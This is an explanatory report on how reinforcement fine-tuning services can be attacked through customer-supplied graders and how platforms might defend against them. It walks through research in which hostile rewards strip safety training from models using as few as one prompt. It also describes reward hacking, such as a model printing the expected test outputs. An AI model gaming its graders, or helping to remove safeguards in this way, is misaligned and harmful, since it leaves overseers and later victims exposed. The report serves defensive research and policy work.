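# Defending reinforcement fine-tuning against untrusted or adversarial reward providers

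## How fine-tuning on a customer's reward works, and who controls what

Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts a trained language model to a particular task by scoring its answers. The company that holds the model (the platform) lets a customer supply a grader, which can be a program, a second model or a remote service that gives each answer a numerical score. The platform has its model answer the customer's questions many times, then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, whose service is called Tinker, have all sold it in some form. Typical uses are narrow and professional. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, suggests making medical diagnoses from guidelines and finding relevant passages in case law.

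Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that the customer uploads. A customer who wants the model to give bad answers must therefore upload bad answers, which the platform can read. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the uploaded file contains prompts and may also contain reference answers. The model writes the answers it learns from, and the customer's grader scores them. OpenAI automatically screens training files before a job begins, but screening the file alone cannot show which answers the grader will reward.

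The models that customers fine-tune have already had safety training, which taught them, among other things, to refuse dangerous requests. The customer's scores affect this behaviour like any other, so if refusals score low, the model refuses less often. The reward provider, the party that controls the grader, can therefore influence whether the model keeps its safety training. How much influence it has depends on how the customer and the platform divide the work.

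### One training step

*Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks through the grader and a defence against them, splits the training cycle into four stages: drawing a prompt, writing answers, scoring them and updating the model. OpenAI's guide gives a worked example that fits this scheme, in which a model learns to answer questionnaires about a fictional company's security.

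The platform draws a prompt from the customer's dataset, such as "Do you have a dedicated security team?" The model writes several answers, which differ because its word choices are partly random. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to each prompt. The grader then scores every answer. In OpenAI's example, half of the score comes from checking whether the answer has the right label ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and half comes from another model's assessment of the explanation. The platform then updates the weights and moves to the next prompt.

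Huang and colleagues use a common recipe for the update, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares the answers to one prompt with each other. With G answers in the group and rewards r₁ to r_G, each answer gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage means that the answer did better than its group, a negative one that it did worse. Leaving out some stabilising terms, the training then minimises

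loss = −(1/G) × Σᵢ Aᵢ × (average log-probability of the tokens in answer i)

where tokens are the word fragments in which a language model writes. For an answer with a positive advantage, the loss falls when that answer becomes more probable, just as if the customer had uploaded it as an example to imitate. For an answer with a negative advantage the loss falls when the answer becomes less probable. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the grader's single number reinforces or suppresses the whole text.

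One of the stabilising terms, clipping, is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* explains that GRPO compares each token's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that generated it, and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1. This keeps a single batch of answers from changing the model too much. But the comparison resets with every new batch, so the model can still change a lot over hundreds of steps.

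Reinforcement fine-tuning can only amplify answers that the model already gives occasionally, which limits what a hostile provider can do. OpenAI warns customers that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve, since no answer ever scores higher than the others in its group. Likewise, if a customer wants to reward harmful answers, the model must already produce them occasionally.

### Why capping the rewards does little

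Suppose the model writes four answers and the grader scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4, about 0.433. So the answer that scored 1 gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about 1.73, and the other three get −0.25/0.433, about −0.58 each.

Now multiply the rewards by 100. The mean becomes 25 and the standard deviation 43.3, and the advantages come out at 75/43.3 and −25/43.3, which are 1.73 and −0.58 again. The factor of 100 appears above and below the line and cancels. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing either, since the mean absorbs it. (Some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G inside the standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. The cancellation is the same.)

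GRPO also scales up small differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.49 are almost equal, but they also give advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. Forcing all rewards into the range from 0 to 1, or a narrower one, therefore does not limit what the provider can do. OpenAI clips the output of model graders to a declared range, and Amazon advises customers in its documentation to keep scores normalised. Both are sensible for stable training, but under GRPO neither prevents a provider from favouring wrong answers.

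The normalisation itself limits how large an advantage can be. The squares of the advantages in a group always add up to G, so no answer can get an advantage above the square root of G − 1. That is 1.73 for a group of four and about 4.8 for the groups of 24 that Huang and colleagues used. The provider can't exceed this limit, but can reach it without large rewards. The provider controls how the answers are ranked and their relative spacing, and swapping the order of good and bad answers reverses the direction of training without weakening it. The model learns something from every group except those in which all answers have the same reward.

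This holds for standard GRPO, but some services depart from it. OpenAI describes its method only as policy-gradient updates, a family that includes GRPO, and doesn't say whether it divides by the spread. Tinker's standard recipe skips that division. In Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 05*, four answers to an arithmetic problem receive rewards of −0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The code only subtracts the mean of 0.65, which gives advantages of −0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. Multiplying those rewards by 100 would multiply the advantages by 100 too.

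Capping rewards would help somewhat there, though less than it seems. The tutorial updates the weights with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size, so a factor applied evenly to all rewards mostly cancels out a second time. A factor applied only to selected prompts would not cancel out, and those prompts would then outweigh the rest of the batch. The larger problem is that on Tinker the customer's own code turns rewards into advantages, so the platform never receives a reward it could cap and would have to cap the advantages instead.

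### KL divergence and the reference model

To speak of how far training has moved a model, one needs a fixed point and a measure of distance. The fixed point is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which puts a number on how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single prompt it is

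KL = Σₐ P(a) × log( P(a) / R(a) )

where P(a) is the probability that the model in training gives answer a, R(a) is the probability that the reference model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. In plain words: take the answers the model gives now, work out how many times likelier each has become than it was at the start, and average the logarithms. If nothing has changed, the result is zero.

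If the reference model refuses a request 99 times in 100 and the trained model refuses it half the time, the divergence, counting only those two outcomes, is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61. If the trained model never refuses, the divergence is ln(100), or about 4.61. The measure is an average over the prompts tested, and a model can change completely on a few questions while staying close to its reference on nearly all the others.

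Many GRPO set-ups add a penalty to the loss, equal to a coefficient β times the KL divergence, to limit how far the reward can move the model. The value of β varies widely. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of models that cheat on programming tasks, trained with eight answers per problem and β = 0.1, and ran a comparison with β a thousand times smaller.

Who controls the KL penalty also varies. According to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, Tinker's standard reinforcement losses contain no KL term, partly because later work found the one in the original GRPO mathematically inconsistent. The company suggests subtracting a KL penalty from the reward instead, and supplies code for it. The advice is sound, but a dishonest customer can omit the penalty.

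### What the platform can see of a grader

Graders range from rules that the platform can read in full to services where it sees only the output. Text comparisons are among the most transparent. OpenAI's *Graders* defines a string check as returning 1 if the answer equals or contains a reference text and 0 otherwise. A similarity grader measures how much the answer and the reference text overlap. The platform has the rule, the reference texts and every score, and it can work out before training starts how any possible answer would score.

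With a prompted model grader, the customer writes instructions and one of the platform's models assigns the score. OpenAI allows only nine models as graders, all its own. The platform can read the instructions, and OpenAI's format also has the grading model write out reasoning steps that a reviewer can read alongside the score. The score is less predictable than that of a string check because it depends on how the grading model interprets the instructions.

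Sandboxed Python gives the customer more freedom. OpenAI and Microsoft both run up to 256 kB of the customer's code, for at most two minutes at a time and without network access. The platform has the complete source, though 256 kB is enough for logic that a reviewer would struggle to follow. The code runs on the platform's machines and cannot access anything outside them, so the platform can also test it on answers it chooses and observe the scores. OpenAI already lets customers test a grader on a sample answer in this way. Both companies also let customers combine several graders with an arithmetic formula. The platform needs to inspect that formula too, because a minus sign reverses what a component rewards.

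On Amazon's Bedrock service, part of the grader can run outside the platform, where Amazon can't inspect it. Bedrock scores answers with a Lambda function, which is the customer's own code running on Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* explains that Bedrock sends the function the conversation and any reference data, and the function returns a total score. The function can run for up to 15 minutes and call outside services. If it relies on an outside service to judge answers, reading its code no longer shows what the grader rewards. The customer can also change that service in the middle of a job, whereas a string check or Python grader submitted with the job stays fixed.

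Microsoft's endpoint grader uses no hosted code. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes it as a call to a remote address, meant for customers who need ground truth stored elsewhere or who want to write the grader in another language. The platform sends an answer and gets a score back. Its complete record of which answers scored well provides a good deal of evidence about the grading rule, but the platform has to infer the rule from that record.

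Tinker gives the customer control of nearly everything. The customer writes an environment, a program that supplies the prompt and then returns a reward for what the model does. The customer's code also runs the loop around the environment. It requests answers from Tinker's servers, scores them, computes the advantages, and sends back sequences of tokens with an advantage attached to each position. Thinking Machines can therefore see which texts a customer is making more or less likely, but not the rewards or the reasons for them. A customer can also write a custom loss, which may not use advantages at all. Other companies sell the same kind of interface. Baseten accepts advantages from the customer's own reward model, and Fireworks AI accepts custom losses written as arbitrary Python functions (*Loss Functions*).

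Huang and colleagues, who modelled their attacker on a Tinker customer, assume that the customer controls the prompts and rewards but cannot change how answers are generated or how the model is updated. This assumption fits Bedrock and Microsoft's service, but not Tinker, where, according to Thinking Machines' documentation, customers organise data generation themselves and can choose or write the loss. A defence that requires the platform to insert its own answers among the model's, or to alter the loss when something looks wrong, would therefore need a more closed service than Tinker, where Huang and colleagues demonstrated their attack.

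The division of control under each kind of grader looks like this:

| Grader | Prompts | Answers | Rewards | Updates | Weights | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String check (OpenAI, Microsoft) | Customer | Platform | Customer picks the rule, platform runs it | Platform | Platform | Platform |
| Prompted model (OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon) | Customer | Platform | Customer writes the instructions, platform's model scores | Platform | Platform | Platform |
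| Sandboxed Python (OpenAI, Microsoft) | Customer | Platform | Customer writes the code, platform runs it | Platform | Platform | Platform |
| Cloud function (Amazon Bedrock) | Customer | Platform | Customer | Platform | Platform | Platform |
| Remote endpoint (Microsoft, private preview) | Customer | Platform | Customer | Platform | Platform | Platform |
| Whole environment (Tinker) | Customer | Platform's model, called by the customer's code | Customer | Customer designs them, platform carries them out | Platform, with a copy for the customer on request | Either |

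The customer often sets the learning rate or the number of passes through the data, even though the table lists the updates under the platform. The customer's grader also determines which copies of the model are kept, since OpenAI saves one at each validation step and keeps the three with the highest average reward.

The last two columns matter most once training is over. A platform that keeps the weights and serves the model can test it before serving it, as OpenAI does, and withdraw it later. Tinker's customers can download the models they train, as the research firm Sacra notes in *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*, and after that the platform no longer controls them.

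### The services in late 2026

OpenAI, whose graders are the easiest to inspect, is ending self-serve fine-tuning, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start new jobs since 7 May 2026. The same restriction has applied since 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will extend to everyone else on 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning may have ended already. The only model that OpenAI's guide lists for it is o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025, and OpenAI had scheduled both o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026.

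Microsoft still offers reinforcement fine-tuning on its Foundry platform for o4-mini and, by invitation only, for GPT-5, which it moved out of preview in May 2026. Microsoft (2026) added three GPT-4.1 models to its range of model graders in April. Under the retirement schedule it published in June, the base version of o4-mini was to retire on 16 October 2026. New customers lost the option to train o4-mini when the base model retired, but existing customers can keep training it until at least 16 April 2027 and use the resulting models until October 2027. GPT-5 is due to retire on 6 February 2027. Endpoint graders, the least transparent kind on Foundry, were still in private preview in the June documentation, so as far as the public record shows, only customers Microsoft has admitted can use them. Microsoft had not published their interface.

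Amazon launched its reinforcement fine-tuning service with only its own Nova 2 Lite model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning*, and has since added open-weight models, whose weights are public. Customers can score outputs with either custom code in a Lambda function or a foundation model acting as judge, and can deploy the finished model on Bedrock with one click.

Tinker has by far the longest list of models. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed the company's own Inkling models alongside versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Nemotron and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. The largest, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Training the smallest GPT-OSS model costs about 40 cents per million tokens. Most of these models are open-weight, so a customer with enough hardware could train them without a platform. Tinker removes the need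 for that hardware, which few customers would have for a model as large as Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

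## What makes a reward provider adversarial

A grader can train a model in the wrong direction because the customer designed it badly, because an intruder changed it, or because the customer wants a dangerous model. It helps to define these cases before discussing defences, because the company running the training should warn a customer who made a mistake but stop one who wants a dangerous model.

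*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward, which reflects what a system's designers want, from the observed reward, which is the number the learner receives. A corruption function maps the true reward in each situation to the observed one, leaving it unchanged where nothing has gone wrong. The paper assumes one set of designers, whose wishes define the true reward. But a fine-tuning service has to account for both the customer's wishes and the platform's rules, and a grader can satisfy either while violating the other.

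### Four ways for rewards to go wrong

A malicious customer wants behaviour that the platform forbids, and supplies a grader that rewards it. The grader does what its owner intends, so the platform has no better version to recover and can only compare the scores with its own rules. Although this customer supplies every reward, most of them may be honest. In the default version of the attack that Huang and colleagues simulated, only one prompt in five came from a set of harmful requests. The rest came from an ordinary task, which a simple rule scored correctly.

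A compromised grader belongs to an honest customer, but an outsider controls its scores. The customer's original grader still defines the correct reward, so the customer can run a clean copy on the logged answers and compare the scores. The risk is greatest when the grader runs outside the platform, because an intruder can then alter it during a job.

A careless customer has acceptable aims but a grader that rewards something else. Someone who wants concise summaries might reward brevity alone, so an empty answer would score highest. The reward the customer intended isn't written in any code, so somebody has to recover it by scoring a sample of answers by hand. Huang and colleagues count such accidents as part of the threat. They argue that a platform serving the resulting model is responsible for limiting the damage, whatever the customer intended.

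The case of one hostile provider among many doesn't arise in the services described so far. Microsoft, for instance, accepts one grader per job, and although that grader can combine several others, the same customer supplies them all. A hostile provider can be one of many when several parties train a shared model, as in federated learning, where each party keeps its own data and sends only updates. If ten hospitals contribute equally and one is hostile, a tenth of the reward is bad. The other nine hospitals' scores show roughly what a correct score looks like, if they grade similar answers.

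| Case | Who is harmed | Share of the reward that is bad | Correct reward to compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer | Victims of the model's later misuse, and the platform that serves it | The customer's choice, up to all of it | None, only the platform's rules |
| Compromised grader | The customer and its users | The intruder's choice, up to all of it | The original grader |
| Careless customer | The customer and its users, sometimes outsiders | Depends on the flaw | The customer's intentions, once somebody has written them down |
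| One hostile provider among many | The other providers and everyone who uses the shared model | At most that provider's share | The other providers' scores, if comparable |

Research on reward poisoning usually gives the attacker a corruption budget, which limits how much reward it can change. Such a limit is built in only when the hostile provider is one of many.

### Noise and reward hacking

Graders also make random mistakes. Suppose a grader should return 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, but misgrades one answer in ten at random. Correct answers then average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but correct answers still score higher on average, so training slows down without changing direction. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* warns of this effect on tasks where experts disagree about the right answer. Corruption is worse because its errors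 may not average out. If a grader always favours one kind of wrong answer, more training makes the model worse.

In reward hacking, the model finds answers that score well without doing the task, and nobody has tampered with the grader. Everitt and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and earned a high score while losing every race. The observed reward differed from the true reward only in that loop.

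A careless customer's grader differs from a hackable one partly in when it fails. The careless customer's grader misranks the original model's answers, while the hackable grader ranks those correctly and fails only after training pushes the model towards answers the grader's designer didn't anticipate. Checking a grader on the original model's answers therefore catches the careless customer but can miss the hackable grader. The distinction isn't sharp, since any grader that a model can exploit must have some flaw, and Everitt and colleagues treat both cases as corruption.

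Microsoft advises customers to watch the average reward on the training data and on a separate validation set, because a large divergence suggests reward hacking. This test is weak because the same grader scores both sets, so a shortcut that works on every prompt raises both averages together. A malicious customer's job would also raise both together, because the model is learning what the grader rewards.

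### Why scores cannot reveal a purpose

Imagine a security laboratory with written permission to attack a client's systems, and a criminal gang with no such permission. Both want a model that writes exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. Both run each answer against a test machine and return 1 if it breaks in and 0 if it doesn't. The platform would like a test that accepts the laboratory and rejects the gang. The argument that no such test can work has four premises:

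1. The test's only inputs are the prompts, the answers and the scores.
2. The laboratory and the gang use the same prompts and return the same score for every answer.
3. The test's verdict depends only on its inputs, plus chance if the test has a random element.
4. The platform wants to accept the laboratory and reject the gang.

The test therefore rejects the laboratory and the gang with the same probability, p. It wrongly rejects the laboratory with probability p and wrongly accepts the gang with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1 whatever p is, so the test does no better than a coin toss.

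More data doesn't help the platform tell the gang from the laboratory. If the platform planted probe responses among the model's answers, both graders would score them identically. Testing the finished model doesn't help either, because training the same starting model on the same prompts and scores with the same settings produces the same result, apart from random variation. Even the grader's source code may not help, since the gang can submit the code that the laboratory would have written.

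*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes a similar argument about requests to a model. In one of its examples, a user asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Whether answering is safe depends on who is asking and why. Some safety systems infer this from the conversation, where the user can make things up. A customer can likewise lie when describing what a grader is for.

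Everitt and colleagues prove a more drastic result about learning from corrupt rewards. If the true reward and the corruption function can be any functions with values between 0 and 1, then a learner's worst-case shortfall from the best achievable true reward is at least half that of the worst possible learner. The proof pairs each world, with true reward r, with a second world whose true reward is 1 − r. The second world's corruption function turns 1 − r back into r, then applies the first world's corruption. The observed rewards are identical in both worlds, so the learner behaves identically, but the more true reward it gets in one world, the less it gets in the other. Over 100 steps, behaviour that gets 80 points of true reward in the first world gets 20 in the second.

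Unrestricted corruption removes all connection between the observed reward and the true one, so the paper's positive results need extra assumptions, such as a set of situations in which the reward is known to be correct and a limit on the number of corrupt ones elsewhere. For a platform, the nearest equivalent to the known-correct situations would be prompts for which it already knows how an acceptable grader should score the answers.

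### Two objections

Most attackers may not bother to imitate a legitimate customer. The argument holds if even one matching pair exists, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are. Huang and colleagues took prompts from BeaverTails, a general collection of harmful requests, and rewarded the model for harmfulness itself, which nobody would mistake for a security laboratory's work. An attacker who wanted to pass as a laboratory would have to drop most of those prompts and reward only exploits. This would limit what the attacker gets, at least if training on exploits leaves the rest of the model's safety training intact.

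This is a good reason to test scores anyway. There seem to be no published figures on how often attackers pose as legitimate fine-tuning customers, so it is unclear how many attackers such a test would catch. A larger share of attackers would probably pose as legitimate customers once platforms began to reject the crude attempts.

The other objection is that the platform does not need to tell the two customers apart. If it bans all customers from training a model to write exploits, rejecting the laboratory is no longer a mistake, and the scores may contain all the information the platform needs. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) separates acceptable use policies, which govern what users do, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model does. A platform can enforce a model behaviour policy without knowing who the customer is.

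Huang and colleagues' defence, Bait, plants harmful answers among the model's own and raises an alarm if the planted answers score at least as well as the model's on average, whatever the customer's motive. If the planted answers included working exploits, Bait would flag the authorised laboratory as well. It would then reverse the sign of the rewards, so the laboratory would be paying for training that made its model worse at writing exploits.

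A blanket ban removes the need to tell malicious customers from legitimate ones, but it blocks both, so it makes most sense where there are few legitimate customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which controls who may use Claude models for advanced security work, combines blanket bans with selective permission. It prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data for every participant, but lets approved organisations develop exploits. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, though a criminal can get around this rule by not stating their intent.

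### Four hard cases

A hospital might reasonably want a model that tells doctors a dose is dangerous without a paragraph of caveats, and so use a grader that rewards blunt medical advice. If the grader also checks the advice against clinical guidelines, none of the four cases applies, even though the model loses some of its caution. If the grader rewards only bluntness, the customer is careless, because a confident wrong answer scores higher than a hesitant correct one.

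Even a small bonus for tone can matter under GRPO, because tone alone determines the advantages whenever all the answers in a group are equally accurate. The platform can distinguish the two graders by submitting pairs of answers that are equally blunt but differ in accuracy. The platform doesn't need to know much about the customer, because medicine has standards of correctness that don't depend on the customer's wishes.

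Partisan persuasion has no comparable standard. A grader that rewards essays for moving readers towards one party does what its owner wants, whether the owner is a registered campaign or a covert influence operation. The platform can detect the slant by submitting equally well-written essays for both sides and comparing their scores. But slant is poor evidence of malice, since any campaign would reward its own side. Whether the provider is adversarial depends on the platform's rules. If they ban political persuasion, the campaign and the influence operation both break them, and the scores are enough to show it. If they allow campaigning by groups that identify themselves, the platform has to find out who the customer is.

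A reward for working exploits does not by itself show that a provider is hostile, because OpenAI has trained a model for the same work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model that looks for flaws, confirms that they can be exploited, and is trained to stay within the scope its users define. OpenAI officials said GPT-6 had developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). OpenAI reported the flaws, and all of them now have patches. Requiring the grader to also reward staying within scope would not help, since a criminal can name the victim's network as the scope.

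The problem may be smaller for other security skills, such as detecting attacks and hardening systems. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers funding to test the hypothesis that such skills help defenders more than attackers. If so, a platform could let any customer reward those skills and check the identity only of customers who reward exploitation or evasion.

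A grader that rewards passing tests by any means looks like an ordinary one, since OpenAI lists code that must pass automatic tests among the main uses of reinforcement fine-tuning. Suppose the grader returns 1 whenever all the tests pass. The model may learn to write working code, or it may learn to recognise the tests and print the expected outputs, which is reward hacking. If the original model's answers already contained such tricks and the grader gave them a reward of 1, the customer was careless. But a customer who wants a model that cheats could submit the same grader on purpose. The platform can detect the cheating with hidden tests that the grader doesn't use. These tests provide the missing correct reward, but they don't show what the customer intended.

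### What vetting and gated access add

Identity checks can help the platform distinguish the laboratory from the gang even when their scores agree. Microsoft's invitation-only training of GPT-5 is the clearest case of gated access among the fine-tuning services. In its documentation, Microsoft asks interested customers to contact their account team but gives no criteria, so the restriction may have as much to do with business as with safety.

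Far more is public about programmes that control the use of models for security work. These programmes don't cover fine-tuning, but a platform could ask for the same evidence from a customer who wants to reward exploit code. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed that developers block exploit-writing for most users and allow it for authenticated researchers, with more logging. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) justifies the company's own programme on the grounds that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

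That programme is now called Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in a form and passes a "Know Your Business" check by the verification company Persona, and OpenAI then reviews its eligibility. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, covers exploit development and needs separate approval. GPT-6 Cyber, which is within that tier, also needs its own approval. Customers may use their access only for internal security work and may not resell it. OpenAI's abuse policy bans "dual-use" activities carried out with malicious intent or without proper authorisation, but an exploit's code doesn't show whether either applies.

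Anthropic asks for more specific evidence. A penetration-testing firm, which attacks its clients' systems with their permission, can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document such as a client reference. A company's in-house team has to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and this permission is what separates the laboratory from the gang in the identification argument.

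Wybitul puts the one-time cost of commercial identity verification at under $2 per user, and says it is mainly useful for deterring misuse and leaving a trail for investigators. Professional certificates are harder to fake, but they aren't available in every country, so requiring them could shut out legitimate researchers. Linking real identities to what people ask also risks surveillance and leaks.

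Vetting can also make score-based tests more useful, because the platform can check the grader against the customer's declared purpose. If a company signs up to train a model on tax questions but its grader gives high scores to exploit code, something is wrong, although the platform can't yet tell whether the company lied or an intruder changed the grader.

A vetted customer can still misuse a model, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Vetting also does little about careless customers or honest ones whose graders an intruder later takes over, since both pass every identity check. The platform may also know less about customers who come through another company. OpenAI notes that it can have less direct visibility into who uses its models on third-party platforms and for what purposes.

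When Tinker launched in 2025, it admitted users from a waitlist, which BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* described as vetting that could help prevent abuse. The company dropped the waitlist that December and opened the service to everybody, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker: General Availability and Vision Input*. Customers must still follow an acceptable use policy, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* gives the company the right, but not the obligation, to monitor their compliance. The policy gives the company grounds to act against a customer who breaks it, but somebody has to notice the breach first, and by then the customer may have downloaded the trained model.

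## What hostile or faulty rewards do to aligned models

### An attack through Tinker

Huang and colleagues used Tinker to test what a hostile customer could do to a safety-trained model. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 80 epochs on harmful requests from BeaverTails, using another model to reward harmful answers. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts, but if an epoch means one batch of 16, as in its other experiments, there were at most 1,280.

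A judge model, Qwen3-8B, rated the model's answers before and after the attack. The paper treats the average rating, called the harmful score, as a percentage. This score rose from 5.34 to 53.00 on BeaverTails. It rose more on AdvBench (from 0.17 to 67.69) and HarmBench (from 0.25 to 79.20), two collections of harmful requests that the attack had not used. The mean of the three scores rose from 1.92 to 66.63. The paper gives the starting mean as 0.21, which leaves out BeaverTails. According to the abstract, such an attack can cost as little as $20, but the example there is Inkling, not GPT-OSS-20B.

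In the paper's other experiments, Qwen3-8B both supplied the rewards and judged the results. If it did so on Tinker too, the model may have learned to write answers that suit this judge, and the scores would overstate the harm. But that can't explain all of the change. After the attack, the model complied with a request for help attacking software, which it had refused before, although Huang and colleagues found nothing on that subject in the training prompts. In its written reasoning, the model also switched from explaining why it must refuse to planning an answer, even though the grader received only the final answers. This is probably because GRPO reinforces the whole response, including the reasoning.

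The attack also works, though less strongly, when only one prompt in five is harmful. In simulations outside Tinker, with an arithmetic card game as the ordinary task, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B's harmful score on BeaverTails rose from 6.75 to 28.6. The model also learned to solve the card game 92% of the time, so training would have looked successful to a customer who checked only the declared task.

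### Sixty-four prompts, then one

Earlier studies measured how few prompts such an attack needs. They used open-weight models outside any commercial service, so the researchers controlled the whole training process.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmRLVR*, trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 64 harmful prompts for 100 to 200 epochs. GPT-4o-mini then rated the models' answers to 820 other harmful requests from two test sets. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, where 5 means the answer fully carries out the request. The average was 4.94, and 96% of the answers got a 5. Before the attack, the four models with dedicated safety training got a 5 on at most 10% of the requests in either test set. These ratings are more trustworthy than those from Tinker because a model other than GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards. People also rated 50 of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini's ratings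 were within one point of theirs on 48.

The number of prompts mattered surprisingly little. With only ten, 89% of Llama-3-8B's answers still got the top rating. Liu and colleagues had also removed the KL penalty, which a customer of a closed service may be unable to do. But when they restored it, Llama-3-8B's share fell only from 97% to 94%.

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) managed this with a single prompt, which asks for a piece of misinformation. Microsoft, where the researchers work, calls the prompt relatively mild because it mentions no violence, illegal activity or explicit content. They used it to train fifteen models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, typically for one to ten epochs, with another model as the grader.

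The reported attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model carries out) rose from 13% to 93% for GPT-OSS-20B on Sorry-Bench, a test that covers 44 kinds of harmful or sensitive request. It reached at least 60% for every kind, including many unrelated to misinformation. On AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, the rate rose from zero to between 91% and 96%.

On a fifth test, StrongREJECT, the attack success rate reached only 46%. StrongREJECT gives less credit to answers that comply but aren't much use, so the lower figure suggests that the model lost its refusals more completely than it became useful to a criminal. This rate isn't comparable with Huang and colleagues' harmful score, which averages a judge's ratings.

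### Why the attacker needs no harmful examples

Liu and colleagues needed only questions for their reinforcement attack, because the model under attack generated the answers and the grader identified the harmful ones. They needed a separate set of harmful answers only for a comparison with supervised fine-tuning, and got those from a model without safety restrictions.

Rewarding harmful answers can train a model to comply even if it nearly always refuses at first. If it complies with a harmful request once in a hundred tries, the probability that a group of 24 answers contains at least one compliant answer is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. If exactly one answer complies and the 23 refusals all score the same, GRPO gives the harmful answer an advantage of 4.8 and each refusal −0.21. The update makes compliance more likely, so the next groups contain more harmful answers to reward. If the grader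 gives partial marks, training can start without any full compliance, because GRPO also reinforces answers that are slightly more forthcoming than a flat refusal.

A hostile reward works only if the model can already write the harmful answer. Most language models can, because safety training mainly teaches them to withhold it. This seems less true of image generators. Russinovich and colleagues trained a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion on 200 prompts for sexual images, and its rate of harmful images in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%. The effect on violent and disturbing images was weaker and less consistent. The researchers suggest that an image model may never have learned some harmful concepts, so undoing its safety training would not make it produce them.

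The dependence on the model's own answers may also explain why Liu and colleagues could not repair the damage by reversing the rewards. They trained the attacked Llama-3-8B on the same 64 prompts, this time giving refusals the highest score. The share of fully harmful answers fell only from 96.9% to 96.5%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 81% to 53%. The same procedure reduced the share from 29% to 0.4% in a DeepSeek model that had no dedicated safety training but had fully carried out only that 29% of harmful requests beforehand.

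Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training imposes only surface constraints, and that simply reversing the rewards cannot restore them once an attack has broken them. Both results also fit the narrower explanation that a grader has almost no refusals to reward when a model almost never refuses. A platform that notices the attack can avoid the problem by returning to the original model.

### What is left to screen

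When an upload contains no harmful answers, a filter can look only for harmful questions. Liu and colleagues' data contain 64 of these, but Russinovich and colleagues' data contain only one. A strict filter could reject any file with one doubtful prompt, but it would also block customers with good reasons to include some, such as a company training a model to recognise misinformation.

Even if the upload looked harmless, the model later writes the harmful text on the platform's machines, where the platform can inspect it.

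### What happens to general ability

Platforms and customers might notice an attack if it made the model worse at other tasks. Liu and colleagues tested for this with film reviews, news classification and school mathematics, and compared their attack with a supervised one. The table gives the average accuracy on the three tasks.

| Model | Before | After supervised attack | After reinforcement attack |
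|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.3% | 66.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.9% |

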